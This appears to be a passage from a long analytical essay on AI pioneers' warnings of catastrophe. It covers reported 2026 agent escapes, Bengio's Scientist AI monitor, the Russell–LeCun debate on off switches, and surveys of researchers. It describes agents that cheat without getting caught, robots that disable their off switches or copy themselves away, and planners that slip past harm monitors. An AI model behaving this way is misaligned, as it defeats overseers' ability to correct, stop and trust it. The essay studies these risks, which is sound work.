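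Penalising bad behaviour may not solve the problem. Bengio warned in the same essay that companies may be selecting for systems that cheat without getting caught, according to a Chinese article, *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？* (董). Suppose, for example, that an agent earns 1 point for a task that looks finished, loses 1 point when its trainers catch it cheating, and gets nothing for an honest failure. Honest work succeeds 60% of the time, so it averages 0.6 points. The trainers catch clumsy cheating 90% of the time, so it averages −0.8. They catch clever cheating only 10% of the time, so it averages +0.8, and training will favour it over honesty. With these rewards, the trainers would have to catch more than a fifth of the clever cheating for honest work to score higher on average.

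In the same article, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, blames the summer's incidents on weak containment, not an inherent drive towards autonomy. He and Bengio could both be right, because poor security explains how the agents got out but not why they tried. Bengio calls his account a set of hypotheses, and testing them would require comparing models trained in different ways.

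### LawZero and the Scientist AI

Bengio had started work on an alternative well before these incidents. In February 2025, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argued that the danger lay in agents that plan and act on their own across almost every kind of task. It proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. That June Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build one. He said he was responding to growing evidence that leading models deceive, cheat, hack and try to preserve themselves (Fortune, 2025). Philanthropic backers gave LawZero $40 million, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*.

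The design separates predicting what an agent will do from being an agent. It works roughly as follows:

1. The system learns to treat "somebody wrote that the drug is safe" and "the drug is safe" as different statements. A language model that only imitates text has no reason to separate what people say from what is true.
2. A user gives it a statement, and it returns the probability that the statement is true, given the evidence.
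3. Training takes no account of what happens after people read the answers, so the system gains nothing by influencing events.
4. When an untrusted agent proposes an action, a monitor asks the system how likely the action is to cause serious harm, and blocks the action if the probability is above a set limit.

Suppose the statement is "this program will send customers' data outside the company", and that 100 of every 10,000 similar programs leak data this way. The program contacts an unknown server, as do 90% of the programs that leak data and 5% of those that don't. Of the 10,000 programs, 90 leaking ones and 495 harmless ones would therefore contact an unknown server, so the probability that this program will leak data is 90 out of 585, or about 15%. A monitor with a limit of 1% would justifiably block it, but more than five out of six programs blocked on this evidence would be harmless.

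The third step, the most original, addresses forecasts that cause what they predict. Suppose a system is rewarded for correct forecasts about banks. If it announces that a bank will probably fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure, making the forecast correct. Training on such results would reward the system for causing failures. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a LawZero paper, proposes "consequence-invariant" training to remove that reward. The system would still predict the effects of its own announcements, but it would treat them as facts about the world rather than as choices.

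Bostrom raised the main technical objection to this kind of design in 2015. He told the New Yorker that a system that only answers yes or no might not be safer, because "there might be agent-like processes within it". To predict what a skilled liar will do, a network has to represent lying and planning somewhere in its weights. Consequence-invariant training removes one reason those processes might start steering the answers, but it doesn't prove that none will. The network also only approximates the probabilities the theory requires. Hinton's 2006 method had a similar gap, because its guarantee applied to an exact training rule that he replaced with a faster one. An error in a safety monitor could do far more harm than the little that shortcut did.

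People could also turn the predictor back into an agent. A program that repeatedly uses it to find which of a thousand actions is most likely to make money, and then takes that action, is pursuing a goal even if the predictor isn't. The system's safety then depends on whoever writes the program and sets the limits. Even if those limits keep the risk of each action low, the total risk can be high. If an agent takes 10,000 actions, each with an independent 0.01% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%.

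The project has made Bengio more hopeful. He told Fortune in January 2026 that he had felt "desperate" three years earlier but was now very confident that it is possible to build AI without hidden goals, according to HotNews.ro's *Cel mai citat cercetător din lume afirmă că a devenit mult mai*, a Romanian report of the interview. In September Canada and Germany gave LawZero C$300 million, so he now leads an organisation whose funding depends on governments taking both the danger and his remedy seriously. But he was warning of catastrophe two years before LawZero existed, so the money can't explain why he started.

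### Where knowledge of neural networks helps

The case for catastrophe needs several premises, and they call for different kinds of knowledge.

| Premise | What one needs to know to judge it |
|---|---|
| Networks that predict text well understand it | Neural networks, and what "understand" means |
| Identical copies can pool what they learn | Neural networks and computing |
| Backpropagation learns better than the brain does | Neural networks and neuroscience |
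| Machines will overtake people within a decade or two | Neural networks, but also chips, data and investment |
| Trial-and-error training produces systems that pursue goals | Reinforcement learning |
| Those systems will seek control and hide it | The theory of goals, and experiments on recent models |
| People will fail to notice or stop them | Computer security and institutions |
| Companies and governments will build them anyway | Economics and politics |

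Hinton and Bengio are unusually well qualified to judge the first three premises and can reasonably claim expertise on the fourth. Those four are mainly about how capable the machines will be. The danger comes from the remaining premises, which they know less about. Neither is known mainly for work in reinforcement learning. In judging companies, Hinton can draw on ten years at Google and Bengio on advising governments, but many other people have comparable experience.

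### Numbers and warnings, 2023–2026

Bengio told the Australian broadcaster ABC in July 2023 that he put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at about 20%, without specifying a time frame. He has since preferred to describe what could go wrong.

In December 2024 Hinton put the chance that AI would lead to human extinction within 30 years at 10–20%, as reported in Magyar Nemzet's *A mesterséges intelligencia a következő harminc évben kiirthatja az emberiséget* (2024). He had previously said 10%. Earlier in 2024 he told an audience that his own estimate was above 50%, but that he gave 10–20% in public to allow for the opinions of people who think the risk is smaller.

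On 9 September 2026 the BBC's Newsnight asked Hinton about a claim by Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, that AI had a greater than 10% chance of killing all humans within a decade. Hinton replied that "a 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate", according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026). He added that nobody knows how to give a sensible estimate, though NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that he thought it would be "very foolish" to assume a figure as low as 1%. Some headlines presented his reply as his own forecast of more than 10%, when he had only called Coxon's figure reasonable.

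Accepting a 10% risk for the next decade is a more alarming view than the one he gave in 2024, because a risk of 10–20% over 30 years, spread evenly, is about 3.5–7% per decade. The change seems to come from his timeline. 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), a Chinese account of the Newsnight interview, reports him saying that he once thought in terms of 30 to 50 years, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps 10 or fewer.

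Bengio's official work is more guarded than his interviews. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, whose second edition appeared in February 2026 with contributions from more than 100 experts. The report concluded that existing systems did not yet have the abilities to escape human control, and that experts disagreed about how likely this was in future. On 15 September, after the Hugging Face attack, he told the news agency AFP that humanity is "losing control". In the interview, published in The Korea Times as *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he called the destruction of humanity "an extreme" and said that even the shutdown of a banking system would be very serious. He wants treaties and institutions like those for nuclear weapons. He also said that "people like me have been expecting this for a long time", though he himself has expected it for about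 three and a half years.

Bengio's hopes for the Scientist AI are consistent with his fears, because he thinks safe systems are possible but companies are building unsafe ones. He was still warning of danger on 24 November, when CBS News published *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

Hinton sounded calmer in a Guardian interview on 3 November. He denied being a "doomer" and said "my gut is that we're still in control", though he also thought humanity might have been better off never developing AI, according to NDTV's *Godfather Of AI Warns Of 'Chernobyl-Like' Blackout Event Soon*. Khaama Press' *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of Major AI Crisis by 2027* reports that he wants a regulator that makes companies show a model's benefits outweigh its harms before releasing it, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medicines.

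In the same interview, according to the Romanian news agency Mediafax, he compared the summer's incidents to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and predicted an AI equivalent of Chernobyl by the end of 2027. He had in mind an attack that causes a huge power cut, or a failure that stops the financial system for a week. He expects people to recover from it and hopes it will frighten governments into acting.

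## Researchers from the same tradition who disagree about catastrophe

LeCun thinks the incidents of summer 2026 show only that some companies are bad at computer security. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that OpenAI's agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed". Forlini's headline combines two of his answers. He had "zero concerns" about the incidents, which he called totally preventable, as Constantin (2026) also reports in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*. He said separately that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

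### Too limited to take over

Part of LeCun's confidence comes from his low opinion of language models. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said they do not reliably understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions (Nam, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, 2026). He also said that AI can prove theorems and pass professional exams, but robots still struggle with household chores that a ten-year-old can do without training (金融界, *图灵奖得主杨立昆*, 2026). He accepts that language models have become very good at writing code.

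That concession matters because an agent doesn't need to know how a cup falls to find a security flaw in a website. The agents that broke into Hugging Face understood enough to do it. LeCun's criticism is a good reason to doubt that language models will soon run factories or armies of robots, but it is a weaker reason to dismiss attacks that take place entirely in software.

LeCun also expects progress to be gradual. According to iNews24's Korean report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* (2026), he called an AI takeover science fiction at the Seoul event, arguing that AI improves step by step in many fields and that no superhuman machine will appear overnight. He said that, given proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. Aviation became safe partly because engineers learned from crashes, each of which killed a limited number of people. The comparison works if the early failures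 of powerful AI are survivable too, and much of his disagreement with Hinton is about whether they would be.

LeCun told Fortune that he fears extinction less than regulatory capture, in which the dominant companies shape the rules to keep out smaller competitors (De Agostini, *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*, 2026). He has a stake in this because his company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion, and its central bet, according to Fortune (2026), is that large language models are the wrong tool. But he was making the same argument about catastrophe in 2019, when he worked for Facebook and AMI did not exist.

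### A robot that fetches coffee

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. They said that evolution gave animals a survival instinct and that nothing similar shaped AI. LeCun posted the article on Facebook at the end of that September, and Stuart Russell, Bengio and others replied in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the exchange.

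Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered with a toy problem. A robot earns a reward only for fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch it off before it finishes, and the robot has a button that disables the person. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of being switched off is p. If the robot leaves the person alone, its expected reward is 1 − p. If it presses the button, it gets 1. Russell called it "a simple mathematical observation" that the robot should therefore press the button whenever p is above zero, even though it has no survival instinct or desire for power.

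LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it irrelevant, because nobody would be stupid enough to build a powerful machine with such an objective and no safeguards. He compared the argument to warning that cars without brakes will kill people. The obvious safeguard is a penalty, D, for disabling a person. Pressing the button is then worth 1 − D, and the robot leaves the person alone as long as D is larger than p. A penalty of 1 is always enough, because the most the robot can lose is the coffee, which is worth 1.

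LeCun added that the robot's interest in survival ends once it has delivered the coffee. This is true of a single errand but not of a standing job. Suppose the robot makes one cup a day for 1,000 days, with a 1% chance each day of being switched off for good. It can expect to make about 99 cups if it leaves people alone and 1,000 if it disables them. To deter the robot, the penalty for disabling people now has to outweigh the value of about 901 cups.

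A designer could set the penalty for disabling people at a million, but would also have to list every other action that needs a penalty. The robot could still lock the kitchen door, hide the switch or copy its program to another machine, and any of these would again earn it the full reward. Zador unintentionally gave another example when he argued that killing people would rarely be a robot's best plan, since it could also put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to prevent. Another participant, Richard Mallah, said there are too many such caveats to write them all into an objective, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before they get it right.

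LeCun also argued that any machine has physical weaknesses, and that people could build a second machine whose only job is to stop the first. He claimed that the specialist would always win if the two had similar computing power. That is often true in games such as chess, but an attacker needs only one opening that the defender has failed to guard. LeCun added that subgoals are weaker motives than built-in drives, and gave the orangutan as an example of an intelligent animal that doesn't dominate others. But orangutans live mostly alone and have little to gain from ruling one another, so we wouldn't expect much domination from them even if Russell's argument is right.

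### Can people correct the mistake in time?

LeCun and Russell came closest to their real disagreement when they discussed Facebook. LeCun pointed out that the company had stopped maximising clicks, and later time spent in the app, after seeing the bad effects. Russell thought this proved his point, because competent engineers had still given the wrong objective to a system that wasn't especially intelligent but reached billions of people. LeCun found it unremarkable, because governments and companies can't foresee every effect of the incentives they set and change them when problems emerge. He thought this would be easier with machines because engineers can rewrite a machine's objective directly.

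LeCun listed points he thought they agreed on, including that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed objective and that people must therefore be able to update it. He thought they still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system that is both powerful enough to threaten humanity and impossible to correct. Bengio answered that this risk grows with the system's power, because a more capable system is better at exploiting the gap between what its designers wrote and what they meant, and its mistakes do more damage, which leaves less time to react.

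Russell proposed making machines uncertain about what people want instead of giving them fixed objectives. He and three colleagues had worked out a simple case in 2017, called the off-switch game. Suppose a robot estimates a 60% chance that its plan is worth +1 to its owner and a 40% chance that it is worth −1. Going ahead without asking has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the robot lets its owner decide, she will allow a good plan and switch the robot off before a bad one, so the expected value is 0.6. The robot therefore does better by leaving its off switch working, even without a list of forbidden acts.

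The result depends on the owner's judgement and on how uncertain the robot is about its plan. If she makes the wrong choice a fraction e of the time, letting her decide is worth 0.6 − e, so the robot does better by ignoring her if her error rate is above 40%. A robot that is certain its plan is good gains nothing by asking. Nobody has shown how to train a large neural network to keep the right amount of uncertainty about its goals.

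Mathematicians have since tried to prove that capable agents tend to seek power in a much wider range of problems than fetching coffee. Alexander Turner and colleagues showed that in certain kinds of environment, most possible reward functions favour actions that keep many options open, and being switched off closes nearly all of them. But engineers don't pick reward functions at random, and a trained network may not behave like a perfect optimiser. Thorstad argues in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that the leading theorems face five challenges. Russell's example shows that an agent can behave dangerously without a desire for power. It doesn't establish how likely any real system is to behave this way, and he didn't claim that it did.

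Bengio tried to mediate in 2019, when his position was closer to the middle than it is now. He shared LeCun's impatience with Terminator stories and thought such machines were "not for tomorrow", but said it was hard to deny the possibility completely. He suspected that part of the dispute was about how much risk to accept, with LeCun and Zador content with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem and Russell not. Two people could therefore agree on the probability and still disagree about whether to worry, since even a 0.1% chance of killing eight billion people means eight million expected deaths.

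### What AMI Labs is trying to build

Late in the 2019 exchange, LeCun said that nobody had a good design for a machine that pursues an objective in the real world and invents new strategies for reaching it. Until someone did, he said, the participants were "arguing about the sex of angels". He is now trying to build such a machine at AMI, which says its systems will understand the world, remember, reason and plan, and be "controllable and safe", according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*.

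The design rests on the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A program that generates video has to predict every pixel, including the movement of each leaf in the background. A JEPA ignores such detail and predicts an abstract summary of the scene, as Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *AMI Labs ou l’ambition d’une IA qui comprend le monde* explains. LeCun described how planning could work on top of this in a 2022 position paper. In outline:

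1. A network called an encoder turns the current camera images into a list of numbers, s, that summarises the scene.
2. A second network, the predictor P, takes s and a possible action a and predicts the summary of the next scene.
3. During training, the program compares the prediction with the encoder's summary s′ of what really happened, and backpropagation reduces the error ‖P(s, a) − s′‖².
4. To act, the system imagines many sequences of actions, uses the predictor to work out where each would lead, and discards any that would break a limit.
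5. It carries out the first step of the best remaining sequence, looks again and replans.

The system can succeed at the third step without learning anything, because every prediction is perfect if the encoder gives every scene the same summary. LeCun's group has used several remedies, such as an extra term in training that forces the summaries to vary from scene to scene.

Suppose a robot of this kind carries hot coffee across a room, with a limit that keeps the cup at least half a metre from people's faces. The shortest route passes a seated child. The predictor shows the cup coming too close, so the system rejects that route and takes a longer one. A language model controlling the same robot would have learned during training to avoid such routes most of the time, but without a separate check, nothing would stop it if it chose one. LeCun told an audience at Brown University (2026) that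 choosing an action without being able to predict its consequences "might be dangerous".

This would be an improvement because the limits would be explicit, engineers could inspect and change them, and the system would apply them before every action. The design also resembles Bengio's proposed monitor, except that LeCun puts the predictor inside a machine that pursues goals.

The limits block only the harm that the predictor detects, and a planner tends to find plans whose harm it misses. Suppose the system considers 10,000 plans, 200 of which would cause harm and also reach the goal faster than any safe plan. The predictor detects the harm in 99% of such plans. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one harmful plan gets through is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The planner will then select a harmful plan, because it looks safe and reaches the goal fastest. A more accurate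 predictor lowers this risk, but searching through more plans raises it.

Somebody also has to define harm in terms of the encoder's summaries. It is easy enough to specify a distance of half a metre from a face, but harder to specify "Do not manipulate the customer". A system with a list of limits and a separate goal is the kind of machine Russell was describing. LeCun's answer in 2019 was to make part of the objective trainable, so that people could teach the machine how to behave, much as they teach children. Companies already do something similar with human ratings, and Bengio's warning about what raters miss applies here too.

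The technology is also at an early stage. In 2025 LeCun's group at Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video and 62 hours of recordings of robots. It could then plan movements for robot arms in laboratories that weren't in its training data, and Meta reported a success rate of 65–80% at picking up and placing unfamiliar objects. That is impressive after so little robot training, but a safety system would need far better predictions. In Seoul, LeCun admitted that building safety checks into planning is not simple, but he thinks engineers can solve the problem. He also said that fine-tuning alone cannot fully constrain today's language models. His reassurance therefore applies mainly to machines that don't exist yet, while companies are already selling agents built on language models, which he thinks are hard to control.

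### Leaky sandboxes

LeCun's case has always depended on AI developers being reasonably competent. In June 2023 he said humans were "not stupid enough to roll out infinite power" to systems they had not thoroughly tested in sandboxes (Fortune, 2023). Three years later he said OpenAI's sandboxes were horribly designed and that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity.

He can defend both statements, because the agents of 2026 did not have infinite power, the damage was limited, and companies can fix bad sandboxes. But the failure he identified is the kind he used to say people were too sensible to allow, and it happened at one of the richest companies in the field. Forlini notes that an OpenAI safety researcher made the same complaint about cybersecurity that week, but cited it as one of the main reasons AI may do "great harm to the world". Whether poor security is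 reassuring depends on whether companies will fix it before their systems become much more capable.

His remark that the agents did what they were asked can be read the same way. OpenAI had not asked them to attack Hugging Face, so he presumably means they were pursuing the task they had been given. Russell's robot also does exactly what its designers asked.

### Sutton and succession

Rich Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, agrees with LeCun that language models are a dead end, but he doesn't think people will stay in charge. He and Andrew Barto won the 2024 Turing Award for their work on reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. Some of the most disputed steps in the case for catastrophe concern what this training produces, and Sutton knows more about that than Hinton, Bengio or LeCun.

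He set out his position in a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*, and again in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025. His argument runs as follows:

- no government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole or can impose a single plan on it;
- researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works;
- they won't stop at human level;
- over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

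Sutton concludes that AI, or people enhanced by it, will inevitably succeed humanity as it is now. Hinton could accept most of his reasoning, but Sutton thinks people should welcome the change. He sees intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, and thinks people can choose whether to regard them as family or as strangers. In his view, designing minds rather than merely reproducing them is a major step in the history of the universe, and people should be proud of bringing it about.

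LeCun thinks a permanent loss of human control is very unlikely, while Sutton expects something close to it and finds it acceptable, at least if it goes well. Press accounts that divide researchers into worried and unworried misleadingly group the two together. Better evidence about AI could change LeCun's mind, but it wouldn't necessarily change Sutton's, because his disagreement with Hinton is about what is worth preserving.

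Sutton told Patel that he wants the change to be voluntary. This is hard to reconcile with his first premise, that nobody can organise humanity around a common plan. If that is true, nobody can guarantee a choice to the people who object to succession. He also argues that people should accept succession because it will happen, but that doesn't follow, just as most doctors don't see the certainty of death as a reason to stop treating patients.

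### Students and colleagues

Others who trained or worked with the Canadian group are also divided. The table gives dated public statements from five of them. Gomez spoke on a CNBC podcast, as 董 reports, and Ng wrote in his newsletter, *The Batch*. Cho spoke to VentureBeat and Sutskever to Patel. Duvenaud co-wrote the paper *Gradual Disempowerment*.

| Researcher | Link with the group | View and date | Reason | Employer or financial interest |
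|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aidan Gomez | Studied in Toronto; worked with Hinton at Google | The models are the most powerful cyberweapons ever made, but have no inherent drive towards autonomy (September 2026) | Weak containment let the agents out | Chief executive of Cohere, which sells language models to businesses |
| Andrew Ng | Early member of the 2004 programme | Fears of extinction are overblown (December 2023) | Tried and failed to get GPT-4 to start an imaginary nuclear war | Runs an AI investment fund and a teaching company |
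| Kyunghyun Cho | Postdoctoral researcher with Bengio in Montreal | Talk of extinction distracts from real problems (June 2023) | Neglects AI's present harms and benefits | New York University and the drug company Genentech |
| Ilya Sutskever | Hinton's doctoral student | Superintelligence needs limits on its power and should care about sentient beings (November 2025) | Its power could be extreme | Chief executive of Safe Superintelligence |
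| David Duvenaud | Professor in Toronto and a founding member of the Vector Institute | People could lose control gradually, without any AI revolt (January 2025) | Governments and companies will need people less | University of Toronto; formerly worked at Anthropic |

In a direct but limited test, Ng gave GPT-4 a function that would supposedly start a nuclear war, told it to reduce carbon emissions, and pointed out that people cause them. GPT-4 never used the function and instead suggested measures such as a publicity campaign. This shows that OpenAI had trained the model well enough to refuse an obviously terrible option. The experiment didn't test whether a more capable agent on a long task would choose harmful steps that nobody had offered it.

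Cho raised a different objection. He told VentureBeat that he respected Hinton and Bengio, his former supervisor, but warned against "hero scientists" whose claims people accept because of who made them. He thought that spring's US Senate hearings had produced too few concrete proposals for dealing with AI's existing harms.

Duvenaud and his co-authors describe a more gradual route to catastrophe than the coffee robot example. Governments look after their citizens partly because they need taxes, workers and soldiers, and companies respond to people because they need staff and customers. If machines can do the work, generate the tax revenue and even produce the culture, those pressures weaken. Every step might be legal and profitable. LeCun's limits on individual actions wouldn't prevent this, because no single action causes the loss of control. The argument depends more on economics and politics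 than on neural networks, and its weak point is the assumption that voters and governments would let the process continue for decades.

Five people are too few for statistics, and only Gomez made his statement after the summer's incidents. Their financial interests fit their views fairly well. Gomez sells language models and plays down their autonomy, while Sutskever's company is selling the idea that safety is hard and that the company can provide it. But people also choose employers that match their beliefs, so the pattern doesn't show whether the interests or the views came first.

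### What AI researchers say in surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in California, ran one of the largest surveys on the question in October 2023. It contacted people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in the previous year, and 2,778 of them answered, a response rate of 15%. It randomly assigned respondents different versions of the question about extinction.

| Question | Median | Mean |
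|---|---|---|
| Probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same outcome within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| The same outcome, caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures. The last row also shows that people don't hold these estimates firmly. Extinction through loss of control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any cause, yet its median estimate is twice as high. Mentioning a specific cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine.

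All three questions combine extinction with disempowerment, and Sutton's case shows that the two are very different. Respondents who agreed with him could have given a high probability without being worried, or a low one because they wouldn't call succession "severe". In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked about extinction alone. Its AI experts gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and forecasters with excellent records on short-term political and economic questions gave 0.38%.

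A further problem is that only 15% of the people invited to take the AI Impacts survey responded. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of those who answered gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. If nobody among the other 85% agreed with them, the true share would be between 6% and 8%. That is very unlikely, since the invitation gave few clues about the survey's content and AI Impacts had no obvious way of attracting mainly worried people, but with so few responses the survey's figures could still be far from the true share.

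A smaller survey of 111 AI experts, published by Severin Field in 2025, helps explain the disagreement. The experts broadly divided into those who saw AI as a tool people can control and those who saw it as an agent people may be unable to control. While 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that Russell and LeCun argued about. The least concerned were also the least familiar with such ideas. They might worry more if they knew the arguments, or they might not have read about the danger because they considered it far-fetched. Unfamiliarity doesn't explain LeCun's view, since he knows the argument well and rejects it.

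*Sciences et dissonances*, by Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and colleagues, covers researchers in computing, health and the social sciences in Canada from 2012 to 2023 and finds little consensus of any kind. Disinformation was one of the few issues on which nearly everyone agreed, at least on the surface.

Concern about catastrophe was therefore no longer a fringe position among AI researchers by late 2023. Hinton's public estimate of 10–20% was higher than the typical answer, but a large share of respondents gave figures in or above that range. His private estimate of more than 50% would have put him in a small minority. Many respondents were closer to LeCun's view. In a separate question about the long-run effects of AI, about 42% gave less than a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. The survey took place before companies began selling agents that work for hours on their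 own and before the attack on Hugging Face, so it doesn't show how many researchers have changed their minds since.

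## Does being right about neural networks make a researcher's warnings more credible?

Interviewers like to establish Hinton's record before they ask him about catastrophe. In WBUR's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong* (2025), the radio host Meghna Chakrabarti told him that understanding his work would help listeners take his predictions "with much greater seriousness". Hinton recalled that most AI researchers had thought neural networks were nonsense, and added that "they were wrong". The headline of a profile in the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, *Weiß er etwas, das wir nicht wissen?*, means "Does he know something we don't?" The software engineer Bryan Cantrill writes in *Fool's Expertise* (2026), a post on his blog The Observation Deck, that the journalist Ezra Klein made a similar appeal when he asked Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company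 Nvidia, in an interview how he could disagree with pioneers like Hinton.

Written out in full, the argument from track record goes like this:

1. Hinton and Bengio backed neural networks when most experts thought the approach would fail.
2. They were right.
3. People who are right about AI when most experts are wrong probably have better judgement about where AI is going.
4. Whether AI will cause a catastrophe is a question about where AI is going.
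5. Hinton and Bengio judge that it could well cause one.
6. Their warnings therefore deserve more belief than the same warnings from equally qualified people without such a record.

The history supports the first two premises reasonably well, although many others were also right and several of the group's favourite methods failed. The dispute is about the third and fourth premises.

The argument is most persuasive when it is tied to a particular mistake that other experts made. Most experts in 1995 saw that neural networks did little that other methods couldn't do, and assumed this would last. Hinton's group asked what the same networks might do with more data and faster computers. Many people who dismiss the risk of catastrophe today point to things that current systems do badly, so they may be repeating the mistake. If so, even people who can't follow the technical details have a reason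 to listen to the researchers who avoided it the first time.

### How much a record should count

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. The figures in this illustration are invented. Suppose there were 1,000 AI researchers in 1995, and half of them were good judges of AI's future. Suppose also that 30% of the good judges backed neural networks, and only 5% of the others did. The backers would then include 150 good judges and 25 others. Picking a backer at random gives a good judge with a probability of

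(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 0.15 / 0.175 ≈ 0.86

The record raises the chance that somebody is a good judge from 50% to 86%, a big change for one fact about their career to make.

The effect on the credibility of the warning itself is smaller. Suppose good judges are right 85% of the time about whether AI poses a serious danger, and the others do no better than a coin toss. A researcher with the record is then right 80% of the time, and one without it 67.5% of the time. A warning from the first multiplies the odds of serious danger by four, and a warning from the second by about two. A listener who initially put the chance of serious danger at 5% would raise it to about 17% after hearing the first researcher's warning, or about 10% after hearing the second's.

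### Two warnings and a denial

LeCun has the same record and reaches the opposite conclusion, so his verdict counts too. If each verdict favours its conclusion by four to one, the odds multiply:

| Verdicts from people with the record | Calculation | Combined odds of serious danger |
|---|---|---|
| One warning | 4 | 4 to 1 |
| One warning, one denial | 4 × ¼ | Even |
| Two independent warnings, one denial | 4 × 4 × ¼ | 4 to 1 |
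| Two warnings, one a mere copy of the other, and one denial | 4 × 1 × ¼ | Even |

These odds apply to a listener who starts undecided. Whether Hinton's and Bengio's views add any evidence to LeCun's depends on whether they reached them separately. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman argues that if a follower would repeat whatever his guru says, true or false, his agreement gives a listener no new evidence, and neither does the agreement of a thousand such followers.

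Bengio thinks for himself, but he and Hinton didn't form their views in isolation. They have been colleagues for decades, they had come across the same arguments about loss of control, and ChatGPT alarmed them both within a few months. Some of their reasons did differ. Hinton already doubted in 2015 that people could control a more intelligent machine, and his view changed in 2023 partly because he had tried and failed to find a brain-like learning method that could match backpropagation, an experience Bengio didn't share. Suppose there is an even chance that Bengio would have gone along with Hinton whatever the truth. His warning is then worth 1.5 to one instead of four to one (0.9 divided by 0.6), and the combined odds after LeCun's denial are also 1.5 to one, which would barely change anyone's mind.

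The result also depends on which researchers are counted as having been right. Schmidhuber kept working on neural networks through the same years of low support, and he told the Guardian in May 2023 that fears of AI were misplaced. Ng joined the 2004 programme at the start and thinks fears of extinction are overblown. Sutskever, who was in Hinton's laboratory when it was still unfashionable, takes the danger seriously. Including these three brings the count to three researchers who warn of the danger and three who dismiss it. A fair count would weigh each person's independence and knowledge of the subject, which is most of the work that relying on a track record was supposed to save the listener.

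### Minorities that lost

The calculation started with a 50% chance that a researcher was a good judge, which is generous. Reporters are interested in Hinton's opinions on catastrophe because his unpopular view of neural networks proved right, and they rarely interview researchers whose unpopular views proved wrong.

Douglas Lenat, a symbolic AI researcher, was as stubborn and well qualified as Hinton, and just as sure that scale would prove him right. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write down the common-sense knowledge that people take for granted, as logical statements that a program could reason with. He worked on it until he died in 2023, though most of the field came to think he was wrong. Cyc found some commercial customers but never became the foundation for AI that he had hoped for. If it had, journalists would now be asking his colleagues whether AI threatens humanity.

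Suppose 200 researchers each hold an unpopular view about their field. Only 20 of them are good judges, and 30% of the good judges' views turn out to be right, compared with 5% of the others'. Of the 15 researchers who turn out to be right, six are good judges and nine are lucky, so a researcher who was right has a 40% chance of being a good judge. With the same success rates, the chance would be 86% if half of the 200 were good judges. Still, 40% is four times the 10% chance for a researcher picked at random from the 200, so being right is some evidence of good judgment.

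How much to discount the success of Hinton's group as luck depends on whether its members gave good reasons in advance. In 1986 they said that local minima would rarely matter in networks with spare connections, and this held up. LeCun apparently told the sceptical computer vision researchers hosting him that there wasn't enough data yet, which was also correct. The group had therefore stated good reasons for expecting neural networks to work, but it misjudged how much data and computing they would need by a factor of about a million.

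The successes in speech recognition, image recognition and translation are also closer to one correct forecast than to three as evidence of the researchers' judgement. They were separate engineering achievements, but all of them followed from the belief that large networks trained on many examples would learn useful features. Someone who held that belief by luck would have been right about all three.

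### When an extreme forecast comes true

In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang studied what one can learn about forecasters from their spectacular successes. They used the Wall Street Journal's twice-yearly surveys from July 2002 to July 2005, in which about 50 economists predicted figures such as inflation, interest rates and growth. They counted an outcome as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the economists' average forecast, and compared each economist's success in predicting extreme outcomes with their overall accuracy.

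Economists who were better at predicting extreme outcomes had worse records overall. The economist with the highest number and proportion of correct extreme forecasts had by far the worst record in the survey. Denrell and Fang found a similar pattern in two laboratory experiments.

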